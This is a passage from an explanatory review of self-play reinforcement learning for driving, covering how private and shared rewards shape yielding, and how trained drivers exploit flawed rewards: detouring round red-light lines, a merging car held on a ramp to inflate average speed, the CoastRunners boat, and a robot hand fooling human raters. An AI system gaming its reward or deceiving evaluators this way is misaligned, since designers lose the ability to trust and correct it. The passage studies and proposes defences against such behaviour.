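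The trained policy still waits at benchmark lights that stay red much longer than those in training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute this to the policy being reactive. The network has no memory, and nothing in its listed observations indicates how long a light has been red, so it cannot distinguish the sixtieth second from the first. In training, a light that looked like this always changed soon. A network with a memory, trained with minute-long lights, might well learn to run them. The policy does obey red lights, but it learned to do so under conditions that the designers chose, and maximising the same reward under other conditions need not produce the same behaviour.

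Another adjustment suspends the small time penalty while a driver is stationary. The researchers say that this makes drivers more willing to wait at lights and junctions, but the effect is probably small. Over 10 seconds, the exemption saves a driver 0.00025, while the speed reward it misses by standing still is 0.025, a hundred times as much. The mild discounting and the short lights more plausibly explain why the drivers wait.

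The speed reward is private but serves a social purpose. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that it sped up early learning and produced policies that were better at avoiding gridlock. It encourages drivers to choose routes where traffic is flowing over jammed ones. A reason to avoid jams is not quite the same as a reason not to cause them, but the two may often go together. The improvement suggests that goals and crash penalties alone left more gridlock than the designers wanted.

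The training traffic includes drivers that behave erratically. Up to 5 per cent occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The other drivers cannot tell which ones these are. The researchers wanted a defensive driver whose safety does not depend on anyone else's cooperation, which complicates any claim that cooperation emerged. A driver that leaves room for a merging car may be allowing for the chance that the other car hasn't seen it.

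The designers didn't tell the drivers to merge or take turns, but they did decide how heavily to penalise waiting and how long a wait could last. This is partly encouraging for anyone hoping to get cooperative traffic from self-interested drivers, because the adjustments are simple and no driver needs to know the others' rewards. But the cooperation emerged from self-play under the designers' particular settings for waiting.

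### Benchmarks and the 3 million kilometres

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one Gigaflow policy on three outside benchmarks without any further training. It averaged 94.7 on a set of CARLA routes, where the best earlier system scored 88.3. On nuPlan, which is built from recorded drives in four cities, it scored 93.8 against 92.2. In Waymax it scored 99.16 against at most 94.3, on the researchers' own measure, which combines progress, collisions and driving off the road.

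The researchers also reviewed the collisions. Of the 15 in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two from other vehicles running red lights. The researchers judged that the policy could have avoided five of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios.

These results are strong evidence of driving skill but little evidence of mutual accommodation. In each test the policy drives one car, and the surrounding vehicles follow scripts or simple formulas for keeping their distance. Those vehicles don't learn, and they have no interests for the policy to consider. nuPlan's scoring also doesn't penalise running a red light. A separate Waymo test measures how closely simulated traffic matches recorded human behaviour. Gigaflow scored 0.62 on it, compared with 0.72 for the recordings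 themselves and 0.50 for a policy that left every road user standing still, so its drivers only partly resemble people.

In self-play, where Gigaflow drivers share the road only with copies of themselves, they cover more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, for each collision or departure from the road. The researchers estimate that human drivers in the United States cover about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, and as little as 24,800 kilometres per crash in San Francisco.

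The test was easier than training in several ways. Each world had 50 drivers instead of up to 150, all with weights that put safety first. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, used CARLA's ordinary traffic lights, and made each driver perceive its own car as 10 centimetres larger on each side. Drivers made 15 decisions a second, compared with about three in training. The comparison with people is loose because the drivers didn't have to interpret camera images or deal with strangers.

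The cars covered 3 million kilometres in 17.5 years, an average of about 20 kilometres an hour including stops. That is a reasonable speed for a town, so they were not avoiding crashes by hardly moving. Fifty cautious copies of one network can evidently share roads for a very long time with private rewards and no central control. How much this depends on their being copies is a separate question.

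### Scripted traffic, pedestrians and cyclists

Later systems have kept the private reward but changed the road users that the policy trains with. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) were concerned that a policy playing only against copies of itself might settle into a degenerate pattern in which every driver does the same thing. They randomised each driver's reward weights and handling, as Gigaflow does, and added road users and obstacles that the policy doesn't control: cars following assertive or cautious rules, parked vehicles, crashed vehicles, roadworks and pedestrians who step into the road. The maps come from real cities, but the traffic is synthetic, and the policy learns without examples of human driving.

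TerraZero scored 94.19 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow. On InterPlan, which rewrites nuPlan scenes to include accident sites, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner. On the larger version of InterPlan, its lowest component score was 67.1, for progress along the route, while it scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions. The policy therefore falls short more often by failing to get through traffic than by forcing its way through.

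Wu and colleagues use larger penalties to keep drivers from running red lights. A driver loses at least 3 for crossing on red and 5 for violating a stop line, while reaching a goal still earns 1. Delaying a single goal can never lose a driver more than the goal is worth, so a driver with one goal ahead does better to wait, however long the light stays red. TerraZero's drivers need the heavier penalty because they discount future rewards much more steeply than Gigaflow's. Their discount factor is 0.99 per tenth of a second, so a 10-second wait reduces the value of a goal by 0.63.

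The same impatience affects yielding. For a TerraZero driver about to reach its goal, a three-second pause reduces the return by about 0.26. If a crash again subtracts 2, yielding gives a higher return only when going first would raise the crash risk by at least about 13 percentage points, compared with about one in Gigaflow. A driver that maximised TerraZero's reward exactly would therefore take risks at a merge that a Gigaflow driver would not, even though the two rewards look similar and neither has a term for yielding.

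*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together in the TerraZero simulator. Each type moves in its own way and has its own reward, and no two agents share an objective. On the 80 official InterPlan scenarios, the resulting driver scored 67.50, compared with 54.19 for a version that learned only among vehicles, with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On the full set of 335 scenarios the gap was smaller, 70.14 against 66.65. A driver seems to learn more among road users pursuing their own goals than around scripted ones, at least where there are many of them.

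In the same project, Chang and colleagues raised the number of pedestrians in a scene from 64 to 1,024 and measured what share of them spent at least half the time within 5 metres of someone moving the same way. Both this share and the average group size rose with density, although pedestrians received no reward for walking in groups. As a control, the researchers froze pedestrians at random positions, and these formed almost no groups. This control is rather weak, because pedestrians who ignored one another completely would still bunch up if they had to use the same pavements and crossings. Moving pedestrians that cannot perceive each other would make a better comparison.

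SHRED also shows how a private reward can protect someone else. A vehicle's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian. The driver's reward doesn't include the pedestrian's, but the driver will accept a longer delay to avoid hitting a person than to avoid hitting a car. This protection covers only the harms that the designers thought to penalise. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that richer right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the reward and the simulated physics don't capture them. Pal and colleagues were more hopeful about unwritten rules, though their cars had simpler ones to discover.

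According to the SHRED paper, parallel work by Cornelisse and colleagues scales up self-play among vehicles alone, starting from positions recorded in Waymo's data. SHRED and TerraZero instead generate starting positions and goals at random. When Chang and colleagues removed this randomisation from SHRED, its realism score fell from 0.721 to 0.711, so this choice seems to matter less than which other agents are learning.

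### Is any of this more than coordination?

None of these studies measures what a driver gives up when it yields, so an argument that drivers give something up to cooperate would have to rely on behaviour that is hard to explain any other way.

One candidate is the highway experiment by Pal and colleagues. They gave some cars higher limits on speed and acceleration than others, started them at random positions on a one-way road, and let each choose its path. The faster cars ended up on the right and the slower ones on the left. Moving out of the way is probably a slow car's best option, although it looks considerate because the car behind gets most of the benefit. The slow car loses very little by changing position, and if it stays put it risks being hit from behind, for which both cars would be penalised equally. The choice of side is a convention, in this case the reverse of the usual one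 in countries that drive on the right.

The bottleneck is a better candidate. A driver in the open lane is already where it needs to be, and each car it lets in delays it slightly. Under Gigaflow's reward weights, though, that delay reduces its expected reward by less than a one per cent chance of a crash would. A car edging across from a blocked lane could easily present that much risk, especially when its driver may be reckless or may not have seen anyone. The incentive to avoid a collision is enough to explain why the open-lane driver yields.

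If drivers in the open lane give way because of the risk, they should give way to cars that push in, but they should drive past cars that wait at a safe distance, like the one stuck in the side street earlier. Stopping for a waiting car would lower the driver's reward by nearly 0.02 with no benefit in return.

There is a good argument that self-interest is enough where cars' paths cross and a crash is possible. Cars that want to merge push in, drivers let them, and everybody gets past the accident. If nearly all yielding benefits the driver that yields, there is little need for sacrifice. The argument is much weaker where a driver can delay others without endangering itself, as at the congested junction where cars push in before their exit is clear.

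Researchers can change Gigaflow's reward weights without retraining because the weights are inputs, so they can test how much of the yielding depends on the crash penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that lowering a driver's sensitivity to red lights makes it more likely to run them. The equivalent experiment for merging would lower the collision weight only for drivers in the open lane. If those drivers then stopped letting other cars in, the crash penalty would be the reason they had yielded before.

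## How drivers exploit flaws in a private reward

Training reinforces whatever raises a driver's return, whether that is yielding or breaking a rule. The harm from a flawed reward depends partly on the road, because a driver can exploit a flaw only where its surroundings make that possible.

### A boat that never finished its race

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would be racing well. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the boat found a lagoon in which three targets kept reappearing. It circled there instead of finishing the race, timing each turn to hit the targets just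 as they came back. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Points for targets are a reasonable proxy when each target counts once, but they fail when targets reappear and the course has somewhere to turn round. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell the CoastRunners story in a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers, and conclude that nobody can judge a reward without looking at the whole environment. They sort cases of reward exploitation into two overlapping groups, those where the designers have to change a flawed reward and those where they have to repair an environment that lacks a constraint they took for granted. CoastRunners could go in either group, since the researchers could have rewarded finishing or stopped the targets from reappearing.

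The same holds for waypoints on a road. Each driver in the Tartu simulation has a list of up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart at the speed limit, and gets 0.25 for each one it reaches. If waypoints reappeared as the boat's targets did, a driver that could circle back to the same waypoint every three seconds would earn more than one that followed its route.

### Eight checks on a driving reward

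Driving researchers were slow to examine their rewards for faults of this kind. In 2021 Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving, ten of them in detail, and proposed eight sanity checks. Four test for definite faults: whether the function rewards a style of driving instead of its results, whether it ranks two drives as people would, how much crash risk it makes worthwhile, and whether it encourages a bad habit that the trained cars show. The other four are warning signs: leaving out something that matters, counting the same thing twice, tuning the reward until the cars behave, and publishing an incomplete description. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive, although such details can determine whether a driver waits at a red light.

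Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded a style of driving, such as staying near the lane centre or avoiding lane changes, which researchers call reward shaping. Shaping gives an untrained car something to learn from long before it first reaches a destination, but it can also discourage good driving. A car that loses reward for changing lanes has a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one of the reviewed papers, cars in a racing game failed to take the fastest line because their reward kept them in the middle of the track.

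For the ranking check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. If a reward gives 1 point per 100 metres and subtracts 5 for a crash, a car that crashes after a kilometre finishes with 5 points, while the parked car has none. Of the nine published rewards with enough detail for this comparison, seven scored the crash higher.

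The risk check adds a car that arrives safely. Writing G for the total reward of a drive, without discounting, it looks for the share of successful trips p at which driving is only as good as staying parked:

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per crash and compared the results with human crash rates. Under all nine rewards, a car could crash more often than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score better by driving than by staying parked. Under the strictest, it could crash 2,000 times as often as the rough estimate for such drivers. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

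The Tartu reward does little better on these checks. For a driver with eight waypoints, a speed of 10 metres per second and the heaviest crash penalty, a completed trip earns 2, a crash halfway earns 1 − 2 = −1, and staying parked earns about 0, ignoring the small terms for lane position and comfort. The reward therefore correctly ranks the parked car above the crash, but p is one third, which means one crash every 400 metres. Half of the drivers have a crash weight below half the maximum, and for them the reward ranks the crash above the parked car. This is partly deliberate, because the designers wanted some reckless drivers in the training traffic.

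The trained cars do not crash every 400 metres, so these checks poorly predict how cars will drive. A driver can usually avoid a crash by losing a second or two, and training keeps reinforcing that choice however safe the driver already is. A weak penalty matters more when driving safely means giving up more reward, for instance when the only safe option is a long wait. Knox and colleagues also consider the argument that a heavy penalty may teach a beginner never to move. They suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it as the driver improves.

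*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the ranking check by measuring how closely a reward's ranking of many possible behaviours matches a person's. If the person's stated preferences are unreliable, the result is too.

### Why trial and error hides loopholes

Knox and colleagues found no loopholes in the driving papers as spectacular as the boat's. They suspect the designers had already removed any. All eight teams that described their methods used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a car, watched it drive, then adjusted the weights and retrained until it drove acceptably.

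Adjusting the reward after watching trial cars removes the loopholes those cars find. Other loopholes remain because they didn't arise on the test roads or the cars hadn't yet learned to use them. Designers then tend to train the final car for longer than the trial cars, which gives it more time to find them. The published reward looks sound because designers have fitted it to one learning algorithm, one set of roads and one length of training.

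In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found this kind of overfitting in a controlled study of experts designing rewards. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in each situation, whereas the algorithms maximise the total reward over time. These can conflict, as in the boat race, where hitting a target is good at any given moment but spending the whole race hitting the same three is useless.

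Language models can now write a reward, train a policy on it and revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several systems that do this on robot tasks. Nine of the 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl scored above 75 per cent on the benchmark's own reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. To find out whether the learning or the benchmark was at fault, the researchers scripted one robot to hop facing backwards and another to rock in place. Both scored about as well as the nine policies. Two raters is very few, but a robot rocking in place clearly isn't walking. Automated trial and error is faster than manual trial and error, but just as vulnerable to a flawed score.

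Watching trained cars is still one of the best ways to find faults, provided the designers then fix the cause. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly trained Gigaflow policies, watched videos of their crashes and separated bad decisions from errors in the simulator. For example, the simulator had wrongly recorded some cars as leaving the road because of gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide.

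### What went wrong in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues give the most detailed account of such faults in recent self-play driving. They set out to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on the map of a city where they hope to run a real car. The map has 436 kilometres of lanes. Each training episode put 32 vehicles into a square 200 metres across, with more vehicles parked at the roadside and pedestrians crossing on fixed paths. They trained two small networks, one of them a Transformer, the design behind most language models.

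Both did badly in CARLA. On one standard set of routes they got driving scores of 30 and 29, against 93 for Gigaflow. The Transformer completed 84 per cent of the distance, so it could drive, but it lost most of its score to penalties. Sisask and colleagues then watched recordings of the violations to find out why they happened. The recordings show three kinds of fault.

- A loophole: the reward has a term for what the designers care about, but the driver can avoid triggering it without doing what they wanted.
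- A missing incentive: the reward has no such term, so the driver loses nothing by ignoring the matter.
- A mismatch between training and test: the driver does what training rewarded, but the test applies another rule or contains other kinds of traffic.

| Violation in CARLA | Share | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Red lights (110 inspected)** | | |
| The car had crossed the line before the light turned red | 84% | Mismatch |
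| The car went round the line in the oncoming lane | 16% | Loophole |
| **Stop signs (117 inspected)** | | |
| There was nobody to give way to | 62% | Missing incentive |
| The car gave way, but before or after the sign | 24% | Missing incentive |
| The car did not stop and caused danger | 14% | Unclear |

### Round the end of the red line

In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the road, and touching it while it is red reduces a driver's reward by up to 1. The line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane and crossed the junction on red without a penalty.

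The reward terms explain why this can increase a driver's reward. Waypoints are about five seconds apart, so a driver who waits five seconds loses roughly one waypoint, or 0.25. The penalty for driving straight over the line is up to 1. The penalty for facing the wrong way in a lane is at most 0.25 per second, and no more than 0.025 for half of the drivers. If the oncoming lane is empty, a driver from that half can spend two seconds in it and lose 0.05 or less, compared with roughly 0.25 for the five-second wait.

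The cars in the CARLA test had every reward weight at its maximum, so the detour increased their reward only if it was very short or the wait was long. Their tendency to take it may have come from drivers with lower weights, because one network learned from all the drivers.

A heavier red-light penalty would not close this loophole. It would make driving over the line less attractive, but it would not change the choice between waiting and going round. It could even make matters worse, because some drivers who would otherwise have run the light would go round it instead, which adds the risk of a head-on collision. Keeping red lights short, as both Gigaflow and the Tartu simulator do, does not help either, because a detour can still lose less reward than a short wait.

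Most of the recorded violations were unrelated to reward exploitation. CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light changes. The Tartu cars had never lost reward for that, so they had no incentive to avoid it. Using CARLA's count to measure reward exploitation would therefore overstate it about sixfold.

Even so, the loophole is not trivial. In CARLA, the Transformer had a red-light violation rate of 2.20, compared with 0.01 for Gigaflow on the same routes. If 16 per cent of the Transformer's violations there were detours, the detours alone would produce a rate about 35 times Gigaflow's total. Sisask and colleagues can't explain the difference, since as far as they know Gigaflow models lights and the penalty in much the same way. However, Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's own maps, where the lines may be drawn differently.

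### Stop signs and the question of who goes first

The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so the researchers treated the line at every such sign as a yield line and set no penalty for crossing it. The trained cars stopped at CARLA's stop signs only when another vehicle was coming. This was sensible, since the crash penalty was their only reason to stop, and the behaviour accounts for most of the violations in the table.

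The last 14 per cent are harder to classify, because the crash penalty already discourages pulling out in front of another vehicle. The car may have misjudged the gap or expected the other vehicle to give way, as a copy of itself might have done.

To test whether the cars had learned any rule of precedence, Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenarios on the Tartu map. In each, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line, positioned so that they would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions. This is good evidence of coordination, though 63 trials without a collision can't rule out a true collision rate of almost 5 per cent.

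The order in which the cars went had little to do with the traffic code, which requires the side-road car to give way every time. The side-road car gave way in 41 per cent of the scenarios and the main-road car in 59 per cent, a split that chance could easily produce. The researchers then hid the stop lines and ran the scenarios again. The same car yielded as before in 62 of the 63 scenarios. In the remaining one, a side-road car that had previously gone first now gave way, the opposite of what would be expected if the stop line made cars yield. Something else that the drivers observe, perhaps their speeds or the angle at which they meet, probably determines the order.

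This convention works well for two copies of the network. They avoid a crash, neither waits long, and neither's return depends on whether the convention matches the highway code. It would be dangerous with a human driver on the side road who sees the main-road car slow down and can't tell whether it will stop.

Cars learn some traffic rules that have no term in the reward. In 128 scenarios a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, and it moved to the correct lane first in all but one. Turning across another lane risks a collision, so cars may learn this rule from the crash penalty alone, but they can't learn from it to stop at an empty junction, where there is nothing to hit.

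### Pedestrians

The results at crosswalks were similar. In 64 scenarios a pedestrian stood at the roadside waiting to cross, and the car stopped in 39 per cent of them. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14 per cent of cases, passed in front of the pedestrian in 15 per cent, and passed behind them in 71 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which brings the total to 85 per cent. The pedestrian does go first in these cases, but few pedestrians would be happy with a car driving through the space they have just left.

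The reward has no term for courtesy to pedestrians. Passing behind them is what one would expect from a driver trying to avoid a collision and lose as little time as possible.

Caution is enough to explain the 39 per cent figure for stopping when a pedestrian is only standing there. The moving pedestrians in the training traffic all crossed the road, some at crosswalks and some elsewhere, so a driver had good reason to expect a person at the kerb to step out. Stopping still looks more generous in this case, because the driver loses time and the pedestrian gains, as in the earlier test with a car stuck in a side street. A useful control would put an object of the same size at the same spot in training and never let it move. If cars still stopped for pedestrians but not for the object, they would at least be distinguishing the two, though they might only be predicting who will step out.

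### Stand-offs and reckless partners

The Tartu cars became blocked in 17 per cent of the CARLA scenarios. Some of these were the stand-offs described earlier, between a car pulling out to pass and an oncoming vehicle. In others, a car stopped halfway round a tight turn although it had room to finish. The study gives no separate figure for stand-offs.

A stand-off is probably due more to a mismatch between the cars in training and those in CARLA than to a failure of cooperation. In training, every moving car that a driver met ran the same network, so a driver could learn to pull out and rely on the other car to help avoid a conflict. CARLA's scripted cars don't give that help. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies depend too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. Their tests in Waymax fit this explanation. Of 56 failures that they inspected there, 11 per cent happened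 when the car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

A careful driver can also do little by itself in the training traffic. Each driver draws a crash weight between 0 and 1. In the last tenth of the Transformer's training, 49 per cent of collisions involved a driver with a weight below 0.1, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs would include one. Pairs with both weights below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs and 8 per cent of collisions. When one driver had a low weight, the other driver's weight made little difference.

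Even when nobody exploits a loophole, a driver's private reward leaves out the losses it causes other drivers. Suppose a driver with a weight of 0.05 hits one with a weight of 0.9, both at 10 metres per second. The first loses 0.1 and the second 1.8. The simulator also stops any driver with a weight of 0.5 or more after a collision, so the second driver's run ends while the first carries on towards its next waypoint. Sisask and colleagues wanted reckless drivers in the traffic so that the others would learn to cope with them, but the others evidently coped only partly.

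### Would more training fix it?

Sisask and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to train for longer and use larger networks than their current ones, which have around 600,000 adjustable numbers each, about a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. The second is to align the cars explicitly with the traffic code, through additional rewards or human examples.

Gigaflow is the best argument for scale. It used a similar reward, a bigger network and far more experience, and it committed almost no red-light or stop-sign violations in CARLA. But it also differed in other ways, including its maps. Its reward for stop signs is uncertain, because the paper's main text mentions a penalty for running them, but the detailed list of terms in the appendix has one only for red lights. Sisask and colleagues also tried larger networks in preliminary runs, and size made little difference to what the cars could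 do.

Scale should help with incompetence, such as stopping in a tight turn or misjudging a gap. There is no reason to expect it to help with a missing incentive, because a more capable driver only gets better at driving on where stopping earns no reward. Scale may also make drivers more likely to exploit loopholes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that more capable agents sometimes crossed a threshold at which their behaviour changed abruptly and the true reward fell sharply. In driving, for example, it takes skill to swerve round the end of a red line and back into the lane, and a car without that skill has to wait.

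The results from the two Tartu networks are weak evidence of this. On all three CARLA benchmarks, the Transformer completed more of its routes than the other network and had a higher red-light violation rate. But the networks differ in design, and most of the inspected violations came from CARLA's stricter rule.

More self-play doesn't remove a mismatch in traffic either if a policy always trains with copies of itself. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, 2026) took policies trained through large-scale self-play, tested them in several kinds of unfamiliar traffic, and found that they had overfitted to their training opponents.

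### Writing the rules down

An explicit rule can supply a missing incentive quite easily when a simulator can detect the violation. *Argus* (2026), whose rewards are modelled on Gigaflow's, penalises running a stop sign the same way as running a red light. *TerraZero* requires a car to stay below a set speed for a certain time before it may pass a stop sign, so slowing down briefly isn't enough.

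Loopholes need more care because each new rule has its own edge cases. To detect cars running red lights, TerraZero checks the whole area that a car sweeps over between two steps. This should catch a fast car that would otherwise skip over the line between steps, but not one that drives past the end of a line drawn too short. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising any car that drives through the junction while its light is red. Cars could then no longer avoid the penalty by detouring through the oncoming lane. The rule would need an exception for cars that entered legally and are still clearing the junction when the light changes, or they might learn to brake in the middle of it.

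*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) halts a car immediately when it runs a red light. The car then earns no further reward from driving, which deters a car with a long route ahead more than a fixed penalty would. Like a fixed penalty, the halt depends on detecting the violation, so it doesn't stop a car that has learned to evade the detector.

In *DriveZero* (2026), adding an explicit red-light term to the reward reduced the violation rate from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, counting only scenes in which the recorded human driver had obeyed the light. This was a substantial improvement, but about half of the violations remained. All six of the car's nuPlan scores fell, because nuPlan does not count red-light violations and a car that waits makes less progress. A team tuning its reward by trial and error on those scores would probably have removed the term.

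Yielding is the hardest case. Sisask and colleagues say they have yet to find a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a line. Yielding is hard to judge because it depends on what would otherwise have happened. A car may roll slowly over the line and still leave the other driver plenty of room, or it may stop only after forcing the other driver to brake. For behaviour like this, Sisask and colleagues suggest learning from human driving, the approach taken in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

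People can also correct a reward without demonstrating anything. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a hand-written reward, trains a policy on it and asks people to compare that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's. The method then changes the reward only where it was too high. This method suits the red-light loophole well because clips of the trained cars reveal it, and anybody shown a car crossing on red in the oncoming lane would prefer one that waits.

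A reward based on human judgement can also be exploited. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned from people's verdicts on video clips to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping something it hadn't touched. A replay of a junction from above hides much less, but the judges would still have to know which car had priority, and both cars got through safely in all 63 Tartu crossings.

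## How traffic-wide rewards can be raised by blocking some drivers

A private reward leaves out the delays a driver causes to others. A shared reward, such as the average speed of all the cars, includes them, so no driver gains by holding up a queue to save a second. But the average can rise while a few cars do much worse, so a driver trained to raise it may learn to hold those cars back.

### The car that stopped on the ramp

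The best-known case comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used the Flow simulator to study cars joining a motorway. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving that makes each car go as fast as it can and slow down when it gets too close to the car in front. A learned policy controls a few others, including one that has to merge from an on-ramp. The policy observes the positions and speeds of its own cars and of those directly ahead of and behind them, and chooses how hard its cars accelerate or brake.

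The true objective was short commutes without harsh acceleration. For the proxy reward, the researchers replaced average commute time with average speed, which seems equivalent. They then trained networks of very different sizes on the proxy and scored them on the true objective.

The smaller networks merged the car from the ramp, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. The larger ones kept the car stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. Average commute time also rose because the car on the ramp was not moving. As the networks grew, the proxy reward rose abruptly and the true reward fell abruptly at about the same network size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

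The earlier study plotted these rewards without listing the values, but Laidlaw and colleagues later ran the same merge and published figures. Scores closer to zero are better. Human-like driving had a true reward of −2,280. A policy trained on average speed scored −57,380, about 25 times worse, and one trained directly on the true reward scored −930. The team had tuned the training so that exploitation would occur if nothing prevented it. Their figures therefore show how much damage this flaw can do, but not how often a design team would run into it.

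### How an average hides the loser

Suppose twenty cars are on the motorway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go. If the ramp car merges and all 21 drive at 25 metres per second, every trip takes 40 seconds. If the ramp car stops, the other twenty can drive at 30 metres per second, which raises the average speed to 20 × 30 / 21, or 28.6 metres per second, even with the stationary car counted as zero. But if the ramp car's trip takes 300 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting, this lengthens the average trip to (20 × 33.3 + 300) / 21, or 46 seconds.

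| Measure | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 25 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Median travel time | 40 s | 33 s |
| Average travel time of the motorway cars | 40 s | 33 s |
| Average travel time of all cars | 40 s | 46 s |
| Longest travel time | 40 s | 300 s |

Stopping the ramp car improves traffic by the first three measures. The third is easy to use by accident, because averaging only completed trips leaves out any car still waiting when the simulation ends.

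A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed, so waiting longer doesn't lower that average any further. Its travel time keeps growing, though, so the problem eventually shows up in the average travel time.

Average commute time may not get worse until a blocked driver has waited a long time. In this example, the average stays below 40 seconds until the ramp car's trip takes 173 seconds, more than four times as long as it would have taken with a merge. With 100 cars on the motorway, the ramp car's trip could take 707 seconds, nearly twelve minutes, before the average got worse. Average commute time is a better objective than average speed, but it still lets a large majority save a few seconds each by holding up one driver. Designers who object to this need to measure the longest wait as well, or report the ramp and the motorway separately.

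If each driver wants speed, the stopped car meets the earlier definition of costly cooperation, because it gives up 25 metres per second and the other cars gain a total of 100. If drivers want short trips, the same behaviour does more harm than good, because the stopped car loses 260 seconds and the others save a total of 133. In the simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, the stopped car also blocks the cars behind it on the ramp, so they share in the sacrifice.

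The location where a reward is measured can matter as much as the quantity it measures. Pan and colleagues also trained policies to maximise the speed of cars only near the merge, and the true reward again fell sharply as the policies' neural networks grew. They compare this to a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion into local streets.

### Staying close to human driving

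As mentioned earlier, Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy. Take the situations and actions that a base policy produces, and rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over them. The correlation is then

r = E_base[ R̃ × R ]

where E_base is the average over what the base policy does. The proxy qualifies if r is above zero. For the merge, the base policy was a network trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model, and average speed qualified.

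Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a reward can qualify as a proxy even if it scores a car that does so very inaccurately. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the same two rewards, but they measured it under policies from their own training runs. The two findings are compatible because whether average speed is a good proxy depends on how the cars are driven.

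The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to let the policy pursue the proxy but penalise it for straying from the base policy. They compare how much of the time each policy spends in each situation taking each action, a distribution called the occupancy measure. The distance between the two is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E_π[ μ_π / μ_base ] − 1

where μ_π and μ_base are the two occupancy measures and E_π is the average over what the new policy does. Suppose ramp cars are stationary 1 per cent of the time under the base policy and 50 per cent under the new one. Counting only whether a car is moving, χ² is about 24. If the base policy's share were 0.1 per cent, χ² would be about 249. The more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence would rise only from 1.6 to 2.8, so it deters very unusual behaviour less.

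Training then maximises

J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²

where J is the expected return and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This works because of an inequality that Laidlaw and colleagues prove. With every gain measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ]

If r is 0.6, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation with √χ² at 1.1 must raise the true reward by at least 0.2. If the policy moves much further from the base for the same proxy gain, with √χ² at 3, the bound is −2.3 and does not guarantee any improvement. χ² is infinite for any policy that does something the base policy never does.

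In the merge, the best version of this method scored −1,150 on the true reward, half as bad as human-like driving. It closed more than four fifths of the gap between human-like driving and a policy trained on the true reward. The result depended on the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty strength λ | Median true reward over five runs |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54,350 |
| 0.00002 | −1,350 |
| 0.00004 | −1,150 |
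| 0.0001 | −1,380 |
| 0.0002 | −1,850 |

With the penalty set to 0.00002, the median looks safe, but the runs varied so widely that at least one must have gone badly wrong. Too weak a penalty is therefore disastrous, while one several times too strong loses only some of the improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best setting. Designers without access to it can't do that, but they can err towards a stronger penalty.

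In the merge, a simpler penalty that compared only the actions chosen in each situation did nearly as well (−1,290) as the one that compared whole occupancy measures. The theory suggests a larger difference, because small changes to each action can add up. For example, a car that brakes slightly more than a person would at every step can end up stationary.

Penalising cars for departing from human driving also discourages good behaviour that people don't show. If a car could prevent a jam by driving in a way no human does, the penalty would still apply.

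### Training against the worst plausible reward

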